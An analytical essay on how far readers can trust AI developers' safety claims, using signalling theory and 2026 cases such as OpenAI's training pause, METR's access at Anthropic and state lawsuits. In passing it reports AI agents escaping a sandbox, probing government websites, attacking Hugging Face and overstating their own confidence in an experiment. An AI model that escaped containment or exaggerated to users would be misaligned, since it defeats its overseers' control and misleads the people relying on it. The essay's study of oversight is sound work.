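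Now suppose the developer could instead give $50 million to a university for safety research. Both kinds of developer would gain more than they gave, so the gift doesn't show which kind this developer is, even though it costs an honest company five times as much as the inspection. A signal's value depends on how much it costs to fake, and sending it may cost an honest developer very little.

Few acts perfectly separate developers with nothing to hide from those with something to hide. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second would do something, the act has a likelihood ratio of 3.

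### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI. The paper defines them as statements or actions that will make the sender lose something if it backs down or breaks its word. This definition is looser than Spence's condition, because an honest and a dishonest company might lose the same amount. The table gives the paper's four kinds of cost and some of its examples, and the last column applies Spence's test.

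| Kind of cost | How the sender pays | Example in AI | Is it dearer for a developer with something to hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It makes a public commitment that is embarrassing to abandon | Promising to test and evaluate models | Only if somebody notices and punishes a breach |
| Sunk cost | It pays at the start | Building large testing facilities | Not much, since anyone with the money can build them |
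| Installment cost | It keeps paying in future | Continuing verification of AI systems | Yes, if each check could expose a problem |
| Reducible cost | It pays at the start and can earn the money back, depending on what it does later | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret | Yes, if interpreting the model would reveal the problem |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. They thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, and contrasted it with the rush that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so commercial interest doesn't explain the praise for a rival.

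A careless company would have lost the same revenue by waiting, though, so the delay is a weaker signal by Spence's test. It is still some evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because a careless company would have been giving up money for something it didn't value. But it is no evidence that Claude was safe, because a company with a dangerous chatbot has more reason to wait than one with a harmless one.

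### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the cause was an AI agent that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agent had found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running, and that the company would not restart the affected training run.

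OpenAI did not say what these eleven days cost. In August, after an earlier two-week pause in part of its training, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The September pause may have cost less than it seemed. OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). If it used idle training chips to serve customers, it recovered some of the loss, but it has not said whether it did.

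However much OpenAI lost by pausing, a company with a dangerous model would have lost about as much as one with a safe model, and gained more. The pause therefore shouldn't raise anyone's confidence that OpenAI's models are safe, though it might raise confidence that the company takes escapes seriously. Suppose 70% of careful developers would pause after such an incident, but only 10% of careless ones. A careful developer would then be 7 times as likely to pause as a careless one. If public pressure raised the share of careless developers who pause to 35%, a careful developer would be only twice as likely to pause.

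OpenAI was under a lot of pressure when it announced the pause on 25 September. Hours earlier it had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites, and lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If the pause really began on the 20th, five days before the announcement, pressure explains less of it. But outsiders can't see into a training cluster, so they can't verify the starting date, and most readers can't verify that the pause happened at all.

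The timings in OpenAI's account are more useful, because readers can compare them with an earlier promise. In August the company wrote that when its monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September the monitors caught the agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reported that the shutdown took two and a half hours. If the August rule covered this alert, OpenAI missed its own deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI now says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which would fix a slow shutdown but not a delay by staff in ordering one.

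On 28 September OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers could at least see that the model had not arrived. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet the president. As with the pause, holding a model back is easiest for a company that has found something wrong with it, which makes OpenAI's stated reason believable. The delay does not show that OpenAI's other models are any safer.

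Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It could have said this just as easily if it were false. By late September, Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

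### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers got company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what it thinks of the redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

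This passes the test much better than a pause does. Any developer that does it loses some staff time and risks a leak, but one that has misdescribed its evidence also risks having six people read the originals and publicly report the discrepancy. Letting METR comment on redactions matters a great deal, because otherwise the company could black out an awkward finding and readers would never know it had existed.

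The access has already exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was arguably accurate, but without METR's help, readers would have got the wrong impression of how close the estimate was to 2.

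Anthropic had broader redaction rights over that work than the ones it announced. METR wrote in November that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from METR's assessment of research speed, though METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October. It therefore began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Outsiders can't tell how narrow the announced rights are in practice until METR publishes something under them.

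In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small, and dependent on access that the company could withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it received free use of the company's models.

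The complaint about the team's size is hard to answer. According to Bot Mutiny, the November assessment used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. A team that small could easily miss something in a company Anthropic's size. The complaint about the team's closeness to Anthropic is weaker than it was, because METR later published conclusions that were less reassuring than Anthropic's own. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, but it would now have to do so publicly.

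Anthropic also chooses its inspectors. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the company declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI did later examine a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. A company worried about one kind of test could invite evaluators who specialise in another.

A developer's decision to admit METR is separate evidence from what METR finds. Suppose half of developers with nothing to hide would accept such terms, against 15% of the others. Accepting is then 3.3 times as likely from a developer with nothing to hide. If METR's team has a 40% chance of finding a hidden problem, a report of no problems is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as likely when there is nothing to find. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 5.6. The first ratio will shrink as access becomes normal. Companies that signed a White House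 accord in September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and once every developer has agreed, agreeing no longer distinguishes any of them. The second ratio can grow if inspectors get better at finding hidden problems.

### Laws against false statements

A law can turn cheap talk into a costly signal by penalizing false statements. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), does this for some safety claims. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a developer of frontier models may not make "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or how it implements its safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the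 rule doesn't cover a false claim about everyday medical advice.

The law excepts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". This exception helps keep the penalty on the right people. If the law punished every mistake, a careful developer whose tests missed something would face the same penalty as one that lied, so the penalty would do less to distinguish the two. The exception also makes it harder for prosecutors to prove a case.

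The fine is the bigger weakness. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In the earlier example, delaying a launch by a month cost a company $50 million. That company would save money by lying even if it were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. The advocacy group ARI also complained, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), that the law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments.

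State consumer protection laws could cost developers far more. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, which may worry an executive more than a fine that the company pays.

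At least eight states were suing OpenAI by mid-October, seven of which filed on the same day. They accuse it of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Associated Press, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. California sued in November over what it called deceptive safety claims (Associated Press, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*).

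These are allegations, and attorneys general are often politicians who benefit from taking on a famous company, so the suits are so far little evidence about whether OpenAI's statements were false. But other developers can see from them what a safety claim might cost. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers and social media. That case concerned harm to young users rather than statements about tests, so it is only a rough guide to the possible sums.

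Anthropic's filing to sell shares exposes it to a stricter rule. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, contained a material falsehood when it took effect or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove intent to deceive. The company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, though its directors and the banks that sell the shares can. Damages can be as high as the shares' offering price. For a sale of $100 billion, the amount observers expected in September, that limit is 100,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

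Securities law protects opinions more than statements of fact. The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would want to know. "Catastrophic risk remains low" is an opinion. Investors would have a better case if a company published that sentence in its filing but omitted an internal estimate that contradicted it.

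A system card is not normally part of the registration statement. Investors can sue over false statements made outside the registration statement, but they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The same reassuring sentence is therefore stronger evidence in the filing than in the system card. If a reader compares the two and finds the company firm in one and hedging in the other, the hedged version is probably closer to what its lawyers think it can defend. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings, so a long list of dangers there is weak evidence of any one of them.

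### Wealth, publicity and cautious lawyers

An expensive gesture may show only that a company is rich. Eleven days without training could ruin a start-up but barely affect OpenAI, so comparing what two developers spend on safety is a poor way to compare their honesty. Gestures also bring publicity. tbreak reported that Gina Neff, who runs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". The blogger Mowshowitz was very happy to see the announcement, but said that the details and follow-through mattered.

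These objections greatly weaken the pause as evidence, since a careless company could also pause and get the same headlines. The pause is still a modest reason to think that OpenAI responds to escapes. Abandoning the training run is slightly better evidence than the pause, because a company that only wanted headlines could have restarted the run in October.

Anthropic also had a motive for publicity, since it announced METR's access eleven days before it filed to sell shares. But that motive doesn't reduce the risk that a company with something to hide takes by allowing inspection. Wealth doesn't reduce that risk much either, unless the company uses it to influence the inspectors. METR's access therefore remains a credible signal despite both objections, as long as METR can see the important files and say when something is missing.

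Another objection is that companies will respond to legal risk by making their claims vaguer rather than truer. In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the law's rule on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A lawyer might well advise a developer to replace "our filters block 99% of bioweapons requests" with "we take biosecurity seriously".

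Whether readers lose by this depends on which developers become vague. Suppose that without a law every developer claims its filters block 99% of dangerous requests, so the claim has a ratio of 1. With the law, 20% of developers whose claim is true switch to something vague, as do 60% of those whose claim is false. The specific claim now has a ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, and the vague one has a ratio of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Readers get fewer specific claims but learn more from each, and they also learn something from the vague ones. If legal caution instead led 60% of both groups to switch, both ratios would be 1, and neither kind of statement would help readers judge whose filters work as claimed. The good-faith exception makes the first outcome more likely, because it gives honest developers less to fear.

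Nobody has measured these shares for SB 53, and a $1 million fine may be too small to change what anyone writes. The threat of a securities suit is large enough to matter. That threat should add the most credibility to specific factual statements in Anthropic's filing, such as which tests it ran or whether an outside evaluator had access. It should add much less to Anthropic's opinion that a risk is low.

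## When the fear of being caught keeps a developer honest

A lawsuit is only one of the risks a developer takes when it makes a false claim. Customers may leave, regulators may stop believing it, and good staff may go elsewhere. These losses can keep even a selfish company truthful, provided that

gain from the false claim < chance of exposure × discounted loss from exposure

If a false claim would earn a developer $100 million but cost it $1 billion if the truth came out immediately, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 10%. A loss counts for less the later it arrives. If the truth would take two years to come out, and the company values money a year from now at 80% of money today, the loss is equivalent to $640 million today and the chance of exposure has to be above about 16%.

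Deterrence depends on how likely the company's managers think they are to be caught. Managers who feel safe may lie even when the real risk of exposure is well above the level that would deter them if they knew it.

### Claims that nobody can ever check

If nobody will ever be able to check a claim, the chance of exposure is zero and any gain makes lying worthwhile. Even if exposure would cost the company $10 billion, its expected loss is still zero. A statement about a test that left no records comes close to this case, so a reader can rely only on the company's scruples.

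Someone may later check many of the claims that outsiders can't check today, as METR did with Anthropic's August statement about the pace of its research. A developer that expects such a check next year has to allow for it when writing this year's report, so even a customer who must decide now gets some benefit from it. A reader can therefore use a higher h for some of a company's claims than for others.

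Even with a claim as vague as "the risk remains low", an internal email could show that the company didn't believe it.

### Saving a lie for when it matters

A developer with a long record of accurate statements may never have had a good enough reason to lie. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a listener who must decide whether to trust a source whose motives are uncertain. The source can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so even a hostile source has a reason to give accurate and useful information for a while. At some point, the hostile source may do better to lie and "cash in" on its reputation.

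In *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that players in such models usually build trust early, then exploit it, which destroys it. Their own paper is about spies. It opens with the tennis player Andre Agassi, who could read an opponent's serve but avoided using this for most of a match so that it would still work on the points he chose.

A developer that is sure to be caught may still lie if the lie would earn more than its reputation is worth. For example, if its reputation is worth $300 million in future business, it would tell the truth about a minor benchmark when lying would earn $20 million, but it would lie about the safety of its most important model when lying would earn $500 million.

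A good record on small matters is therefore weaker evidence of honesty on a large one. Suppose a reader thinks that 50% of developers are always honest, 20% lie at every opportunity and 30% lie only when the stakes are high. A long run of accurate statements on small matters rules out the habitual liars, which leaves 50 honest developers for every 30 opportunists. The reader's confidence that this developer will be honest when the stakes are high rises from 50% to 63%, and stays there however long the run gets. In the earlier calculation, 37 kept promises would lift an estimate of h to 90%, but they would be much weaker evidence if little had been at stake in any of them.

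*The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) works out when a government should use a resource such as a double agent, given that using it risks giving it away. It illustrates the problem with a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. The best strategy is to wait for a three or higher, which earns $8.25 on average, compared with $7 for accepting the first roll and a $3 loss for waiting for a six. Likewise, an opportunist should strike when the stakes are fairly high rather than wait for the perfect moment.

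Axelrod also suggested a remedy, which is to divide a treaty, where possible, into stages with similar stakes so that cheating is never especially tempting. A developer could similarly release a model to gradually larger groups of customers and let outsiders check its claims at each stage.

### When a lie looks like a mistake

A source that sometimes makes honest mistakes can lie more than once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people with imperfect inside information about an asset. When their announcements turn out to be wrong, the public can't tell whether they lied or were mistaken. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly, "without ever being fully found out".

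Poor safety tests would give a dishonest developer the same cover. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer is honest, and a model the developer called safe then proves dangerous. If the developer's tests miss only 1% of dangerous models, an honest mistake is very unlikely, and the reader's estimate falls to 2%. With a miss rate of 20%, it falls to 32%. With a miss rate of 50%, it falls only to 54%, and a second false assurance would lower it to 37%. Companies with the worst tests lose the least credibility when a false claim is exposed, so fear of exposure may not keep them honest.

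Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, show that complete trust can undermine itself for the same reason. In their model, an AI agent reports how confident it is that it can do a task, and earns a fee if the user hands the task over. A user who was sure that the agent always reported honestly would blame any failure on bad luck. Full honesty can't last, because the agent could then exaggerate without damaging its reputation.

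The researchers also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The experiment tested a language model rather than a company's managers, but a developer also gets paid when people rely on its word.

Worrying about reputation can distort honest advice too. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considered an honest adviser whose listener suspects a bias. If the adviser says what a biased adviser would say, their reputation suffers even if the advice turns out to be right. An adviser who cares enough about influencing later decisions will therefore avoid giving that advice, and in the extreme case the listener learns nothing. For the same reason, a candid developer might understate how safe its model is. But Morris assumes that the honest adviser wants exactly what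 the listener wants, which is seldom true of a company selling a product.

### Staff, leaks and victims

A result is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each person independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure passes the 10% in the first example once 11 people know, and reaches about 40% with 50 people. The non-disparagement terms that OpenAI and Anthropic once used would have lowered these chances.

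Dismissals can also discourage staff from speaking. According to tfa.ph's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door*, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a plan to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, and that the decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who believe her will probably be more careful about what they say.

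People who leave a developer often offer opinions rather than facts that contradict a particular claim. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. One of them, the alignment science lead Evan Hubinger, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Hubinger's and Anthropic's statements could both be true, because the strongest safeguards in the industry may still not be enough.

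Leaks can reveal information about models that no outsider has seen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe staff fears in November. Readers can't judge how much each source knew, so the report is better evidence that the fears exist than that they are justified.

Victims can also expose a failure. In July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. A developer may be able to keep a bad test result private, but it has much less control over what another company says about a break-in.

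### What a rival's lawsuit brought out

A lawsuit can force insiders to testify about statements that the public never heard. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI business, sued OpenAI in 2024 for becoming a for-profit company. In May 2026 the court played recorded testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said under oath that Sam Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* adds that she checked with OpenAI's general counsel and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

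According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. If this was the model Murati meant, her account supports the claim that Altman falsely told others no review was needed, but not the claim that he released the model without one.

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by arguing that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Its lawyers also got a former employee to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI (TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Both points may be fair, but neither is relevant to whether Altman's statement was true.

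The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati. Her testimony deserves some weight because lying under oath is a crime, though she had clashed with Altman and later founded an AI company. Altman might also have misunderstood the lawyers, and in Benabou and Laroque's model that kind of doubt protects a source.

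Murati could check the statement by asking one colleague. The public had to wait until a rival sued, and Murati had left OpenAI more than a year and a half before the court played her testimony. Court cases make exposure more likely, but it can come so late that a company that cares mainly about the next few months will give the risk little weight.

### Races, share sales and the value of trust

Some critics think that AI developers care mainly about the next few months. The false claim described earlier earns $100 million and, if exposed, costs $1,000 million two years later. A company that values next year's money at 90% of today's will be honest if the chance of exposure is above 12%. At 50%, the chance has to be above 40%. At 30%, the discounted loss is only $90 million, so the company will lie even if exposure is certain. In Arghal and colleagues' model, too, exaggeration becomes the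 only sensible choice once the source cares enough about the present.

A race could shorten a company's planning horizon, because a developer that falls behind may have little business left to protect. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Managers who expected to build it within a few years might care little about their reputation afterwards.

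Competition can also reward honesty. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model a judge who must choose between an expert and an uninformed rival, both of whom only want to be chosen. The judge has imperfect information of her own, which can expose a false message. In the best outcome for the judge, the expert tells the truth. This gives some hope that developers will be honest in claims that customers can partly test themselves, but little hope for claims about developers' internal models.

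A stock-market listing can also either weaken or strengthen the fear of being caught. Owners who sell their shares before the truth comes out keep the gain and leave the buyers with the loss. But a damaging disclosure can lower the share price the same day, so executives who still own shares feel the loss much sooner than they would if the company were unlisted. Benabou and Laroque concluded that restrictions on insider trading may be needed where honesty is hard to verify. A rule that made executives hold their shares for several years would give them more reason to consider the long term.

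The argument for trusting a company that markets itself as trustworthy is that it has more to lose if it is caught lying. Fortune noted that Anthropic had largely avoided the public criticism from departing staff that OpenAI had received. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported the company's answer to Coxon alongside its plans for a listing. In the first example, if Anthropic's reputation for safety doubled its loss from being caught, a 5% chance of being caught would be enough to keep it honest.

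But people are also more likely to believe a trusted company, so it gains more from a false claim. If the gain doubled too, the chance of being caught needed to deter a lie would go back to 10%. A good reputation is therefore most reassuring for routine claims, where the company would risk a lot and gain little by lying, and less reassuring when a share sale or the company's main product depends on the claim.

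Nobody has good figures for how much business a developer loses when someone exposes a false safety claim, so it is hard to say which of these effects is larger. The chance of exposure is easier to judge and varies more. Users could expose false claims about a public model's filters within days, which should worry even a company in a hurry. A false claim about an unreleased model, made a month before the developer sells shares, might not be exposed until after the sale, so a reader should use a lower h.

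## Admissions of danger, and whether they serve the developer

Developers sometimes say alarming things about their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release, and in July OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. People seldom lie to their own disadvantage, so an admission that harms the speaker normally deserves more belief than a reassurance. But critics doubt that calling a model dangerous harms the company that sells it.

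### What courts do with such statements

American courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, because the other side can't question the speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. For example, a dead shopkeeper's letter admitting a $10,000 debt to a supplier could be evidence of the debt, but the exception would not cover a letter claiming that the supplier owed the shopkeeper $10,000.

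In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine in his car had confessed to carrying it but said it belonged to someone else. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, since mixing lies with damaging truths is a very effective way to lie. Developers' announcements often mix damaging and self-serving claims too. If a company says that its model is dangerous but that its safeguards make it fit to sell, the first claim may hurt the company but the second plainly helps it, so believing the first gives a reader no extra reason to believe the second.

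The exception rests on the speaker's sincerity, which doesn't guarantee accuracy. A company can honestly believe that its model is dangerous and be wrong.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a developer would call a model dangerous 5% of the time if it were harmless, and 50% of the time if it were dangerous, because the developer often misses the danger or keeps quiet about it. A warning is then 10 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is harmless, which is a likelihood ratio of 10. A reader who had given the model a 20% chance of being dangerous should raise that to 71% after a warning.

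If appearing dangerous also helps sell a model, the developer will issue more warnings whatever it finds. Suppose it now warns about 30% of harmless models and 60% of dangerous ones. The ratio of the two rates falls to 2, so a warning should raise the reader's probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 33%. A reader who can't tell which of the two kinds of developer issued the warning, and thinks them equally likely, should average their rates, which gives 17.5% and 55%. The ratio is then 3.1 and the reader's probability rises to 44%, so this uncertainty alone removes half of the warning's weight.

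The earlier formula for an interested source assumes that a developer that lacks candour always says "safe", so only a candid one ever admits danger. The probability of candour therefore cancels out, and an admission has a ratio of (1 − e)/f. With the tests from that example, this is 0.8/0.05, or 16, compared with 2.2 for "safe" from the same source. Critics who call the warnings marketing in effect reject that assumption, because they think some developers would say "dangerous" whatever they found. If a tenth of the developers that lack candour did so, the ratio for an admission would fall to 9, and if half did, to 3.8.

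### The case that danger sells

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, objected that the company had left out the rate of false positives, how the model compared with existing security tools, and how much human review the findings had needed. Khlaaf told Mashable that the vague language raised the question of whether Anthropic was "trying to garner further investment".

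One of Anthropic's tests shows why such details matter. Mythos Preview turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of attempts, against about 1% for an earlier model. But the test version of Firefox lacked important defences, and nearly all the successes used two bugs that have since been fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic published both the 72% and 4.4% figures, but at least one commentator repeated only the 72%.

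In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Schneier thought many smaller models were just as capable as Mythos. In *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch".

Others think the companies want to influence regulation or change the subject. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, linked the warnings to the companies' planned share listings and their efforts to shape their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the reporter that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarised a similar complaint that the linguist Emily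 Bender made to the BBC.

Khlaaf and Schneier questioned the evidence for Anthropic's claim, but Shoker's point would hold even if every warning were accurate, because a true warning can still be good advertising.

Whether admitting danger serves the developer also depends on the audience. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that portraying AI as immensely powerful scares consumers but helps with fundraising, because it suggests that only a few companies can build it safely. In a poll it cited, only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) added that developers may regret this approach when they go public and have to win over people who dislike AI.

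### What the warnings cost

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, its annualised revenue had more than tripled in three months to $30 billion. It offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure important software. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they introduced the model to large companies that might later pay for it. One critic suspected that the model wasn't ready for release, in which case Anthropic lost little by holding it back. Outsiders can't tell how many sales Anthropic gave up.

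OpenAI warned in August that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The company then restricted what the model would do. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. Some of those customers are probably doing legitimate security work, so the restrictions cost OpenAI some business. But the 91.5% figure is a claim that the safeguards work, so it deserves the usual discount.

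Warnings also invite regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that after the companies warned of danger in September, the Democratic congressman Don Beyer called for swift action, and even Senator Ted Cruz, a leading advocate of beating China in AI, said that guardrails were needed. Critics who suspect regulatory capture think this benefits the companies. It may, but a company that asks for regulation can't be sure of getting the kind it wants. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which suggests that the share sale was not its original reason for doing so.

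A defender of the companies pointed out that they also publish long documents criticising their own products and admitting mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to find. One was accidentally training a model on its own written reasoning, which can make that reasoning less useful for spotting misbehaviour. Such admissions seem unlikely to attract customers.

It therefore makes sense to treat admissions of failure differently from warnings about a model's power. A buyer who reads "Our model is extraordinarily good at hacking" learns that the model is good at something, so a ratio nearer 2 seems reasonable until someone tests it. "We made a mistake in training" only makes the company look careless, so a ratio of 10 or more is easier to defend.

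### Testing the warning about Mythos Preview

AISI has tested both companies' models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into. The table gives the number of attempts in which each model took over the whole network.

| Model and date of results | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
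| Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that no earlier model had completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. But the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

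Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the May results came from a newer version. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in February that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. It later found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" that pace.

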